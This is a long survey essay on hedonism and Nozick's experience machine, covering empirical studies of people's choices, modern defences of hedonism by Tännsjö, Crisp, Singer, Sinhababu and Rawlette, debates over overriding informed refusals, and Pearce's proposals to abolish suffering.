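Nozick also tried to remove irrelevant reasons for refusing. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. In the 1974 version, people come out every two years to choose their next experiences, which put some readers off. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the choice permanent and had friendly aliens provide the machines. The alternative to plugging in should be an ordinary life, not torture, because someone who values reality could still give it up to escape agony.

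The argument applies to any theory on which only mental states matter to welfare. It mostly does not apply to desire theories, because someone who wants real friends does not get them in the machine. But a minority of people would like to plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that they would be better off doing so.

### Plugging someone in by force

The example raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether life in the machine is worse for you, and only this question bears on hedonism about welfare. The second is whether anyone may put you there against your will. Even a hedonist about welfare can answer no to this by accepting side constraints.

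For a hedonistic utilitarian, forced entry is a harder case than the compulsory treatment, because the machine removes most of the usual reasons for caution. Suppose a woman will live for another forty years at hedonic level 6, for a total of 240 units of pleasure. In the machine she would live at level 9, for a total of 360. Seizing her causes 5 units of terror, but she then forgets it and feels no resentment. Because the machine works perfectly, her refusal is no evidence that it will fail to please her. Someone who judges acts directly by total pleasure must favour seizing her unless doing so reduces other people's pleasure by more than 115 units, perhaps because her family grieves or the public fears being next.

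A preference utilitarian has a stronger objection to the experience machine than to the society in *Brave New World*. Huxley's citizens want undemanding jobs and casual sex, and they get them. The woman in the machine wants to write a novel and to be loved by her friends, and neither happens, though she believes both have. Unless all her desires are about her own experiences, many of them go unsatisfied for the rest of her life.

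An official who rejected hedonism might likewise force contented users out of their machines for the sake of contact with reality. Protecting people from being forced either in or out requires a reason why the choice is theirs.

The experimenters asked which life people would choose, or which would be best for someone, so their results bear only on whether life in the machine is worse.

### People who are already in the machine

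In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the example, so that readers imagine they are already in a machine and may leave. People who refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality should choose to leave this one, while those who refuse it only because they prefer the life they have should stay.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tried this on undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. In the story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and that you can be unplugged if you like. De Brigard used three versions, with 24 students for each:

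- Students who learned nothing about their real lives were almost evenly divided, and 54 per cent chose to return to reality.
- Among those who learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent chose to return.
- Among those who learned that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50 per cent did.

In a further version, De Brigard also told participants that life outside the machine was nothing like the life they had known, and 59 per cent chose to stay connected.

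De Brigard attributed these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He argued that the same bias explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, so their refusal is no evidence that they value contact with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees, but it reports only the 13 per cent figure from the prison version, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was. Prison is unpleasant, so a hedonist without the bias would also have stayed in the machine.

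The other results suggest that status quo bias is only part of the explanation. When Weijers gave students Nozick's original example, 84 per cent kept their present lives, although the machine offered them more pleasure. If they did this only out of attachment to the status quo, at least as many of De Brigard's first group should have stayed, since they were not offered more pleasure outside, but only 46 per cent did. This comparison is rough, because the students were different and De Brigard's group had only 24 people. With a sample that small, the 54 per cent who chose to leave is compatible with a true figure of about 35 to 72 per cent. Some students may also have chosen to leave out of curiosity.

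Staying in De Brigard's machine is not necessarily irrational, either. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that anyone who leaves it loses all the relationships they have ever known. He presented a similar story to a more varied group of people in two countries, stressing that they would have to start their lives over if they left, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, offers risk aversion as another explanation and discusses people who find meaning in the online virtual world Second Life. But Second Life users meet real people there and know that the setting is virtual, so they keep most of what Nozick thought we would lose in the machine.

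### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to write an unbiased version. In August 2012 he surveyed four first-year classes in marketing and philosophy, giving each student one of seven versions to read. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 refused to plug in, but about a third of those 66 gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as that the machine might malfunction.

In Weijers's preferred version, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must choose where to spend the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of roughly 80 students, 55 per cent chose the machine, compared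 with 16 per cent for Nozick's original scenario.

Giving Boris an evenly divided past accounted for only the last 12 of the about 40 percentage points in this large shift. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), removing irrelevant features from Nozick's story first added 16 points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself then added 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the pull of the status quo, in which case status quo bias could account for up to 24 of the 40 points.

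Weijers concluded that answers to the Boris case give no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism. With about 80 students, 55 per cent is hard to tell from an even split.

His 2011 wording had said that people in the machine really did make autonomous decisions, while the 2012 wording said only that they felt as though they did. The share choosing the machine was 60 per cent in 2011 and 55 per cent in 2012, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These students do not seem to have cared much whether Boris's decisions were real, though they may not have noticed the change, which was one clause in a long story.

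Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that someone can choose the machine for Boris without being a hedonist, since they might think that reality is good for him but that much greater pleasure is better. This would also explain why so many more of De Brigard's students left the machine for Monaco than for prison.

Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality. Boris had had half his best experiences in each, and both lives would be new to him. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

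Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this severely damages the study. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) raises a second objection to comparisons of this kind, which seems more serious. Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true, and think there is a 5 per cent chance that reality would add 10 units to Boris's welfare. Choosing reality has an expected benefit of half a unit and no downside, so even a fairly confident hedonist should choose it. Rowland's result shows that people give reality some weight, but they might give up reality for a very small increase in pleasure.

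Weijers later tested Smith's point about relationships on Americans recruited online. He offered 140 of them a permanent place in a machine with no other real people in it, and 42 per cent thought accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever they decided, and 68 per cent of this group thought accepting would be best for them.

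Weijers infers that much of the apparent value of reality is the value of existing relationships. He may be right, but hedonists and their critics can both explain the change. Nozick's supporters would say that real friendships are good in themselves, while a hedonist could say that a real life without family and friends may be lonelier, so the machine offers a bigger gain in pleasure. In the first of these groups, people who had felt depressed during the previous week were also more likely to accept. Weijers warns that this could be a coincidence, because he tested many personal traits at once without correcting for the number of tests.

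### A pill instead of a machine

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with less outlandish ways of changing how people feel. They found that 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine, while 53 per cent accepted an "experience pill". Like Smart's electrodes, the pill makes people feel better without creating the illusion of another life, so someone who takes it still sees real friends and does real work.

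| Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine (students, 2012) | 16% |
| Enter a machine (Hindriks and Douven) | 29% |
| Take an experience pill (Hindriks and Douven) | 53% |
| Enter a machine (Americans online) | 42% |
| Enter a machine when family and friends already have | 68% |
| Stay in a machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| Stay in a machine, really in prison | 87% |
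| Stay in a machine, really a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Machine for Boris, with much more pleasure | 55% |
| Machine for Boris, with equal pleasure | 10% |

Status quo bias does not readily explain why people answer differently about the pill and the machine, since both would change a person's life. But the pill is a more familiar and less drastic change, which might account for some of the difference. Rowland's result is harder to explain this way, because Boris has spent half his life in each place and will start a new life whichever he chooses. Together, the answers are roughly what we would expect if most people value both pleasure and reality, and many of them would give up reality for enough pleasure.

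The experiments undermine the claim that nearly everyone refuses the machine because reality matters to them more than any amount of pleasure, but Nozick's argument does not depend on that claim. According to hedonism, reality adds nothing to welfare in itself, so the argument succeeds if reality adds anything at all. Most people seem to think it does, though no survey can settle whether they are right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conclusion that the original thought experiment is dead therefore seems too strong.

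### Philosophers' answers

In a study published in 2019, Guido Löhr gave philosophers and laypeople several versions of the experience machine to test whether philosophers were better at following the rules of a thought experiment. The philosophers contradicted themselves from one version to another and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople had misread the example or added something to it. Some philosophers refused the machine because of a husband, a son or a girlfriend, although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside.

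In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine. About 77 per cent accepted or leaned towards "no", and 13 per cent "yes". That is close to the result for Nozick's version among Weijers's students, but it adds little to the case against hedonism. Many philosophers first met the machine in a textbook that presented it as a refutation of hedonism. Someone can also refuse to enter for the sake of other people while thinking that they would be better off inside.

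### Futures with pleasure but no control

Hedonistic utilitarianism is concerned with what would be good for the whole world, but most of the experiments concern what is good for one person. Kimberly Inglis came closer to the larger question in 2021 by asking participants at a Chinese university about a "universal pure pleasure machine". Every sentient being would be connected to such a machine, which would produce a constant high, something like heroin, with no illusion of another life. Only 5.3 per cent of participants said this was a good future that we should want to achieve.

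Everybody is connected, so nobody outside needs help, which removes one common reason for refusing. The result resembles Moore's reaction to a world containing only pleasure, and it counts against hedonistic utilitarianism more directly than refusals of Nozick's machine do. But people may have suspected that a life of unvarying bliss would be boring, or may have reacted to the comparison with heroin.

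A poll about AI illustrates how hard it is to separate the value of control from the pleasure it brings. For *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed US adults from 14 to 18 May 2026, asking them to choose between two statements. In one, AI replaces people in most tasks and so undermines their sense of purpose and meaning. In the other, it frees people from routine tasks and lets them find more of both. The first was chosen by 64 per cent and the second by 36 per cent. These answers are predictions about what AI will do, and neither statement included a guarantee that people would be happy. A hedonist could share the majority's fear, because people without a sense of purpose are often miserable.

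### Hedonists' explanations of the refusal

Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. If so, people who refuse the machine are still acting on a desire that pleasure shaped, and their refusal does not show that anything other than pleasure is good. This argument depends on psychological hedonism, and the refusals look like evidence against it. A weaker, more plausible version is that some people may refuse the machine because plugging in would be frightening, just as some avoid the dentist although they know they would be better off going.

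Hedonists can also say that people are thinking about their duties. Even a hedonistic utilitarian should usually stay out of the machine, because staying out and persuading two other people to enter produces two blissful lives instead of one. This explains Rowland's result less well, because he told people to ignore everyone except Boris.

Another suggestion is that the machine would kill you. Christopher Belshaw points out that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust as a novelist would find it odd. To prevent this, the machine would have to alter that person's mind so much that somebody else might end up enjoying the experiences. Nozick's readers are supposed to assume that they survive, so this worry also departs from the thought experiment. Survival would matter a great deal to anyone facing a real machine, but much less to a hedonistic utilitarian who accepts the total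 view, since the pleasure adds just as much to the sum whoever has it.

The hedonist's most promising explanation is that an aversion to the machine is useful. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher, notes, as Sidgwick did, that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it. Someone who keeps checking how much they are enjoying a novel will not become absorbed in it. People who believe that friendship, knowledge and achievement are worth having for their own sake throw themselves into them, and probably enjoy their lives more as a result. In ordinary life, a dislike of comforting illusions also protects people from fraud and nasty surprises. So even if hedonism were true, we should expect people to want more than pleasure and to recoil from the machine.

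This is a good explanation of how the aversion could exist if hedonism were true. But like the hedonist's reply to Moore about mistaking means for ends, it gives no independent reason to think pleasure is the only good.

Crisp's explanation also implies that the aversion is useful only while the best pleasures come from real friends and real work. If someone built a machine that reliably gave people far more pleasure, the aversion would keep them from greater happiness, and a hedonistic utilitarian would then have a reason to rid them of it before offering them the choice.

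## The renewed defence of hedonism since the 1990s

In 1973 Bernard Williams predicted that people would soon hear no more of utilitarianism. Tännsjö (1998), in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, replied that the theory was as viable as it had been in Sidgwick's day, even in the hedonistic form that most utilitarians had by then given up. Since the 1990s a small group of philosophers has offered arguments that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and has also tried to explain away contrary intuitions such as the refusal to enter the experience machine.

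### Accepting the unwelcome conclusions

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö made little effort to reconcile hedonistic utilitarianism with ordinary moral reactions. He accepted Parfit's repugnant conclusion and then derived another that he called "ultra repugnant".

Tännsjö's unit of hedonic welfare comes from a puzzle about measurement. Suppose a person cannot tell state A from state B by how they feel, or B from C, but notices that C is worse than A. If only noticeable differences count, then A is as good as B and B is as good as C, yet A is better than C, which is a contradiction. Tännsjö infers that B must be slightly worse than A, even though nobody comparing the two would notice. He takes the smallest such difference as the unit, in place of Edgeworth's just-noticeable increment.

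These units add up. Suppose that torturing a happy woman costs her a billion units, and that it gives one extra unit to each of two billion people who already live very well. None of them notices the improvement, but the total rises by a billion. Tännsjö accepts that the torture would be right. He thinks we resist this conclusion mainly because we cannot imagine very large numbers.

Tännsjö's argument that unnoticed differences are real seems sound. It doesn't show that enough of them can outweigh torture, because that also requires adding them up across people, which critics of utilitarianism reject. Tännsjö admits that neither side has a knockdown argument. He claims that hedonistic utilitarianism gives a good explanation of the moral judgements we would keep after careful reflection. Someone who would keep the judgement that such torture is wrong therefore has some reason to reject the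 theory.

### What makes other goods good

Roger Crisp, in *Reasons and the Good* (2006), distinguishes which things are good for people from what makes those things good. A hedonist can agree that friendship, knowledge and accomplishment are good for a person, and add that they are good only because the person enjoys them. This makes hedonism sound much less narrow. It also fits the intuition that a friendship neither friend ever enjoys does not do either of them much good.

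Such cases show at most that enjoyment is necessary. They are equally consistent with the hybrid views described earlier, on which welfare consists in enjoying something worth having anyway. To rule these out, Crisp has to explain why a real accomplishment seems better than an illusory one that feels the same. He suggests that our esteem for accomplishment comes from commitments our distant ancestors made without much reflection. He may be right, but our liking for pleasure is at least as old.

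Crisp had earlier devised an example that is awkward for anyone who adds up pleasures. A soul waiting to be born may have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who died at 77, or the life of an oyster, which feels only a very mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. At 100 units of pleasure a year, Haydn's life contains 7,700 units. An oyster with a tenth of a unit a year exceeds that total after 77,000 years. Crisp suggests that a hedonist can still choose Haydn, because no amount of a mild pleasure need be as enjoyable as a great one. But then pleasures can no longer be added on a single scale, which was also a problem for Mill's higher pleasures.

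### Singer's change of mind

Peter Singer was a preference utilitarian for most of his career, but in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend Sidgwick's utilitarianism, including its hedonism.

Singer had taken his earlier theory from Hare. On Hare's account, when I judge what someone ought to do, I must be willing to accept the same judgement in the position of anyone it affects, so I have to give their preferences the same weight as my own. This argument does not assume that anything is objectively good, but Singer later came to believe, largely under Parfit's influence, that some things are. Parfit imagined a man who cares about future pain as other people do, unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. If his preference is irrational, however firmly he holds it, wanting something does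 not by itself give anyone a reason to bring it about.

In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik reports that Singer explained on a podcast why he moved from preference to hedonistic utilitarianism. Singer said that only consciously experienced events matter, but that we should understand pleasure and pain broadly.

Parfit's example counts against the idea that all preferences deserve satisfaction, because agony feels just as bad on a Tuesday. But it doesn't establish hedonism. If there are objective reasons to avoid agony, there may also be objective reasons to want knowledge or freedom, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer need a further argument to exclude the latter.

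### Knowing that pleasure is good by feeling it

One such argument is that we can observe the goodness of pleasure and cannot observe the goodness of anything else. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. A way of forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Attending to one's own experience is a reliable way to learn what the experience is like, and it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
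3. No other independent source of moral beliefs is reliable.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

The second step relies on an analogy between pleasure and sound. Someone who attends to the experience of a sound finds that it has a certain volume, just as someone who attends to pleasure finds that it is good. Since introspection is reliable about volume, Sinhababu infers that it is reliable about goodness too. He compares this to Galileo, who could trust what his telescope showed of Jupiter's moons because it had shown distant things on earth accurately.

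Sinhababu supports the third step by appealing to moral disagreement. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, which gives a longer version of the argument, he recalls a scene near the end of the *Odyssey*. Odysseus's son hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. When people disagree this deeply, many must be wrong. So, he argues, the processes behind most of our moral beliefs must be unreliable, and we should keep only the beliefs that come from more reliable ones.

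In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette reaches a similar view by analysing what "good" means. She imagines a scientist who is listing all the qualities of human experience and can describe two of them only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette thinks our idea of intrinsic value comes from these feelings, so pleasure is intrinsically good by definition. Moore had objected that it always makes sense to ask whether pleasure is good. Rawlette answers that the question seems open because "good" can also mean useful, or good all things considered. If someone told us that pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect they meant something else by "pleasant".

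The main difficulty is that "pleasure feels good" and "we ought to promote pleasure" seem to be different claims. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith imagines a conversation with a nihilist, who thinks that nothing has value. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good, and even that nobody can be mistaken about how it feels, but sees no reason to conclude that anyone ought to promote it. Examining the feeling more closely will not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the feeling. Carlsmith also points out that Rawlette's version depends entirely on her definition of goodness, and that feeling pleasure does little to show whether that definition is right.

 

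Introspection alone cannot answer this objection, because showing that pleasure is a real feature of experience does not show that there should be more of it. The loudness of a sound is also a real feature of experience, but that is no reason to increase it.

People also disagree about what they find when they introspect. A comment on the forum post *New Guest Essays on Hedonism* mentions "tranquilists", who hold roughly that an experience free of any disturbance is already as good as it can be, and who do not conclude that pleasure is good when they attend to it. Sinhababu can reply that other beliefs sometimes interfere, as when someone who feels guilty about sex thinks that sexual pleasure is bad. But he treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability everywhere else, so he needs an independent reason to discount it here.

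Sinhababu's second argument does not depend on introspection. He defines the good as whatever should please every possible being with moral feelings, and says that a feeling is as it should be when it represents its object accurately. He argues that feelings, like pictures, are accurate when they resemble their objects, so pleasure is accurate when its object is also pleasure. Everyone should therefore be pleased by pleasure, which would make pleasure good. The comparison with pictures is the weak point, because fear of a bear seems accurate if the bear is dangerous, whether or not the bear is afraid.

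### Whether pleasures have anything in common

These arguments work best if all pleasures share a felt quality, but Parfit denied that they do. Tännsjö replies that we notice the shared quality when it changes, because we can tell that we feel better or worse than we did a moment ago.

Rawlette adds scientific evidence. Patients on morphine sometimes say they still feel the sensation of pain but no longer find it bad. Opiates also calm animals distressed by separation from their companions, which suggests that grief and physical pain have something in common. The physiologist Michel Cabanac and others found that people could rate very different pleasures and displeasures on one scale, and that their later choices tended to maximise the sum of those ratings.

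All of this evidence is equally consistent with pleasant experiences having a feeling in common and with people having the same attitude towards them. Cabanac's subjects could have given the same ratings by asking themselves how much they wanted each experience to continue.

Fred Feldman develops the second possibility in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). He thinks pleasure is fundamentally the attitude of being pleased about something. His man on the beach is pleased to be having the sensations he has, and this attitude unites them. People can also be pleased about facts, such as the end of a war, without having any pleasant sensation.

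This solves Parfit's problem but creates difficulties for the hedonist. If an experience is good because of its subject's attitude to it, the theory again includes something like preference. Feldman fairly distinguishes being pleased about something from wanting it, since people want many things they do not yet have. But an attitude is not much like the volume of a sound, so the argument from introspection becomes harder to make. Tännsjö concedes in a note that he could have stated his own case in terms of a person's desire to go on having an experience.

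Feldman's basic theory counts only the attitudes that people actually have towards what they believe is happening. It therefore gives no protection to the woman in the experience machine, who is delighted with a novel she has not written. Feldman also describes a version in which pleasure counts for more if its object is real. That would give her a reason to stay out of the machine, but it makes the value of her pleasure depend on something other than the pleasure itself.

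### The evolutionary argument

In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not caring about children is objectively good. If there are moral truths that do not depend on our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. Street concluded that there are no such truths. Some hedonists use similar reasoning against every value except their own:

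1. If evolution would have given us a belief whether it was true or false, then our having the belief is no evidence that it is true.
2. Evolution would have given us most of our moral beliefs, such as those about loyalty and revenge, whether they were true or false.
3. The belief that pleasure is good comes from introspection, which evolution made reliable.
4. So the belief about pleasure survives, and we should give up the others.

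Sinhababu defends the third step by arguing that animals needed to know what they were experiencing to learn about their surroundings, so those that misjudged their experiences tended to die. On this view, our belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of a faculty that evolved to be accurate.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution mainly to defend impartiality. They trust a moral intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers agree, and if no evolutionary or similar process explains it away. Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's does well on the last test, because evolution is unlikely to favour equal concern for strangers. Egoism does badly, since natural selection obviously favours creatures that look after themselves.

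But evolution shaped pleasure and pain as well. Rawlette describes the work of Paul Brand, a doctor who treated people with leprosy, which destroys feeling in the hands and feet. Brand made gloves and socks with sensors that warned patients when they were injuring themselves, but they ignored the warnings. When he made the system cause pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, they switched it off. Rawlette concludes that a useful warning has to be both felt and motivating. That seems right, and it also explains why we would think pain bad even if it were not objectively bad, since creatures that did not mind pain would have injured themselves and died.

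Guy Kahane pressed this point against de Lazari-Radek and Singer in 2014. If evolution discredits our partiality towards ourselves and our families, he argued, it also discredits our conviction that suffering is bad. If they can defend that conviction, others can defend partiality in the same way. Sinhababu's by-product theory is perhaps the best answer, but it explains only why we would be right about what pain is like. Carlsmith's objection still applies, because an animal gains nothing from being right about whether its pain is objectively bad.

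Even if the evolutionary argument worked, it would only leave rights unproved, not refute them. Sinhababu agrees, describing his position as doubt about other moral facts rather than rejection of them. So, as in the case of Boris, even a fairly confident hedonist has some reason to be cautious and not violate a right for a small gain in pleasure.

### The case against preferences

Hedonists also argue by elimination. If welfare must consist either in pleasure or in getting what one wants, then problems with wants are evidence for pleasure. Three of these problems come up repeatedly:

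- People can want something because they have false beliefs about it.
- People living under oppression may come to want only what they can get.
- People can want things that will never affect their experience, so they may get what they want without ever knowing it.

Tännsjö thinks that counting only informed preferences, the usual remedy for false beliefs, undermines preference utilitarianism. A man who likes pop music might prefer classical music if he had a more educated taste, but giving him classical music now would only bore him. His better-informed self might recommend more complex pop music, to train his ear. Tännsjö sees two plausible reasons for training it, that the man will enjoy himself more or that he will develop his talents. The first is hedonism and the second is perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in achieving certain objective goals. A preference utilitarian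 can resist this argument by correcting only factual mistakes. A man who drinks acid thinking it is beer does not need a better character, and we can say what he really wants without appealing to pleasure.

Preferences that people have adapted to oppression are a harder case for the preference theory. In 1983 the political theorist Jon Elster compared them to the attitude of the fox in the fable, which decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. A woman whose society has denied her an education may sincerely not want one. Giving people what they want then tends to reinforce what their society has done to them. Tännsjö mentions a wife who does her husband's laundry because she believes it is her duty. On many versions of the preference theory, this adds nothing to her welfare, because her preference is about duty, not her own life. On the hedonist view, it adds to her welfare if she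 enjoys it.

Hedonists face the same problem, because pleasure adapts too. Sen observed in the 1980s that people in lasting poverty learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and so appear less deprived than they are. A hedonist can say that the uneducated woman would have been happier with an education, which is often true. But if she would not have been happier, the hedonist has no grounds for saying she was worse off without one, while someone who thinks knowledge or freedom is good in itself still does.

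People are more evenly divided over wants whose fulfilment never affects their experience. Parfit described meeting a seriously ill stranger on a train. You hope that she recovers, and years later she does, but you never meet again and she recovers without your ever knowing. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes your life go better, although it gives you what you wanted. Tomasik's case points the other way. You are alone with a friend's private diary and can read it without anybody ever finding out. A preference utilitarian can object simply that your friend does not want you to, as with Hare's point about undetected cheating, while a hedonist has to find some effect on how people feel.

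Tännsjö also thinks the preference theory gets its explanation backwards. I may want to do something because it would be good for me, but my wanting it does not seem to be what makes it good. Sen and Williams had said much the same about choice. A defender can answer that satisfying the want is what is good, whatever its object. Tännsjö admits that his argument does not refute this, and replies with another example. Suppose I acquire twice as many preferences and satisfy the same proportion of them, but would rather have my simpler life back. My new life contains more satisfaction, so the theory seems to imply that it is better. This is a good objection to counting up satisfied wants, but it has less force against a theory that goes by what I want for my life as a whole, since that theory can agree that I was better off before.

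Tomasik gives the fullest case for preferences, and in the end leans towards them, provided they are suitably informed. He wants others to respect his wishes and not merely make him happier, so he thinks the Golden Rule requires him to respect theirs. He also imagines a universe containing only Chris, who cares about nothing except building towers of dominoes, and Dorothy, who cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy cares twice as much, Tomasik thinks the fairest answer is to stop the towers. Weighing their preferences settles the dispute without assuming that either is right.

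The hardest case Tomasik raises for his own view is a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured. It hates the torture, yet its desire only grows stronger. Most people would refuse to give the pig what it wants. Tomasik suggests we should count the parts of its brain that are suffering as well as the part that controls its behaviour, and he recognises that this moves him a long way back towards hedonism.

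### From one person's pain to a sum

Suppose that introspection does show me that my pain is bad. Hedonistic utilitarianism also needs the claim that everyone's pain matters to everyone, and that the right act is the one with the best total. Rawlette offers three reasons for the first part:

- When I am in pain, it seems to me that anyone who can help has a reason to do so.
- The feeling of pain contains no reference to a particular person who must act on it.
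- A person is probably no more than a series of connected experiences, so there is no deep fact that could make future pain matter only to the one who will feel it.

Even without these arguments, most people would accept that one person's pain gives others a reason to help. It does not follow that pains add up across people, or that one person's pleasure can make up for another's pain. Someone who would interrupt the football match to rescue Jones can still think that each viewer's pleasure matters. Nobody can introspect the sum, because nobody feels it. Tännsjö accepts this but replies that the sum is made up of pleasures and pains that people do feel. His reply explains what he is adding, but not why an act should be permissible only if it produces the largest sum.

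Rawlette's third reason could also support a conclusion she does not want. If the moments of one life are no more closely united than the lives of different people, trade-offs between people might be as acceptable as trade-offs within a life. But it might instead follow that a later pleasure does not compensate for an earlier pain even within one life.

Sinhababu says we should reject principles that complicate utilitarianism, such as a special prohibition on causing harm, unless someone shows that our belief in them has a reliable source. By the same standard, he must also explain how we reliably know that we ought to maximise. He relies partly on relations between concepts, for example that an action is better to the extent that it makes the world better. He concedes that such relations leave it conceptually possible for a duty to outweigh good consequences.

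### An informed refusal

That concession matters a great deal for when anyone may override another person's preferences, because most of these arguments concern only what is good. Carlsmith describes Phoebe, a physicist who loves her family and is close to an important theory. After ten psychologists declared her of sound mind, she signed a public statement that nobody may put her in an experience machine without her consent. Allan, a neighbour who has become convinced of hedonism, drugs her, puts her in a machine and leaves a lifelike android with her family. Another neighbour, Wendell, thinks this is wrong however much pleasure it gives Phoebe, because it is her life and she refused.

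If Rawlette and Sinhababu are right about pleasure, Phoebe may be better off in the machine, but Wendell can accept that and still object. The complaints about preferences do not help Allan much either, because Phoebe knows what the machine is like and nobody has oppressed her. Tännsjö points out that thinking someone is mistaken about their own good does not make a person a paternalist. Rawlette defends rights much as Harsanyi did, but she allows exceptions, such as killing one innocent person when this is almost certain to save 10,000.

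Tomasik is more hesitant to override preferences. He compares a decision to an election in which different parts of the brain vote. Suppose your brain as a whole would gain from a kick in the knee followed by a day at an amusement park, but you refuse the kick. He is inclined to respect the refusal, although he feels some sympathy for the parts of you that would have enjoyed the rides. He also repeats the familiar warnings that outsiders can make mistakes and that power can be abused.

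Tännsjö argues directly for overriding an informed refusal. He imagines a man dying of lung cancer, in severe discomfort that morphine barely relieves. The man agrees that the rest of his life is not worth living and hopes to die soon, but after thinking it through he refuses a lethal dose because his religion forbids it. His doctor pretends to accept this and secretly gives him an overdose. Tännsjö thinks she does the right thing, assuming no bad side effects. The man's refusal is no evidence that his life is still worth living, because he agrees that it is not.

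To persuade doubters, Tännsjö borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who was not sure it would have been wrong for a Jewish man in Nazi Germany to kill his family against their wishes to save them from the death camps. Tännsjö adds that nearly all of us would stop someone we love from choosing suffering if it were terrible enough. If we would do that for our families, he argues, we should be willing to do it for strangers.

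This is a serious argument against an absolute right to refuse. But the family in Glover's example does not understand what the camps will be like, whereas the dying man understands his situation completely. If only extreme suffering justifies overriding a refusal, refusals must also count for something in ordinary cases.

Tännsjö denies even that, using the example of a retired carpenter who sees each of his children once a year and would like to see them twice, but will not travel because he refuses any increase in his risk of dying. He knows the risk is tiny. A doctor friend offers him a harmless drug that would make him more relaxed about the risk. He refuses, so she hides the drug in his birthday cake. Afterwards he visits his children and thanks her. Tännsjö says without hesitation that she was right, however small the improvement in the carpenter's life.

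The carpenter's thanks are weak evidence, because the drug produced the attitude that makes him grateful. The citizens of *Brave New World* are grateful too. A strict hedonist does not need his thanks, since the extra pleasure is enough to justify what the doctor did, but anyone who doubts hedonism will probably think that she wronged her friend. The example is therefore more useful for showing what the theory implies than for supporting it. Tännsjö takes the implication further than most, writing that if nothing is wrong in principle with changing a person against his will, there is probably nothing wrong in principle with exchanging him for someone else.

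## Proposals to fill the universe with pleasure, 1995–2026

Tännsjö's examples mostly involve one patient or one friend. Since the 1990s, other writers have asked what a hedonist should want from a civilisation that could redesign its members' nervous systems or turn the matter of distant galaxies into something that feels pleasure. Smart had thought such questions could never become practical, but later writers took them more seriously because they expected technology to make such changes possible.

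### Pearce and gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce published *The Hedonistic Imperative* online in 1995. He predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will remove all unpleasant experience from the living world, including animals, over the next thousand years or so. He expects the last such experience to have an exact date, and to be perhaps a minor pain in some little-known sea creature. He replies to readers who find this absurd that a life mostly free of physical pain would have seemed just as unlikely before anaesthetics.

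Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, interviewed Pearce, who listed electrodes, drugs and genes as possible methods and prefers genes. Electrodes like those in Olds's rats reward an animal whatever it does, so it can't tell when something is going wrong. Pearce thinks intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, so he wants people to keep their ups and downs but at a much higher level, which he calls "gradients of bliss". If human experience now runs from −10 to +10, he imagines a range from +70 to +100. A woman whose friend had moved abroad might drop from 90 to 75. The drop could prompt her to telephone him, as sadness does now, although 75 would be far better than anyone's best moment today.

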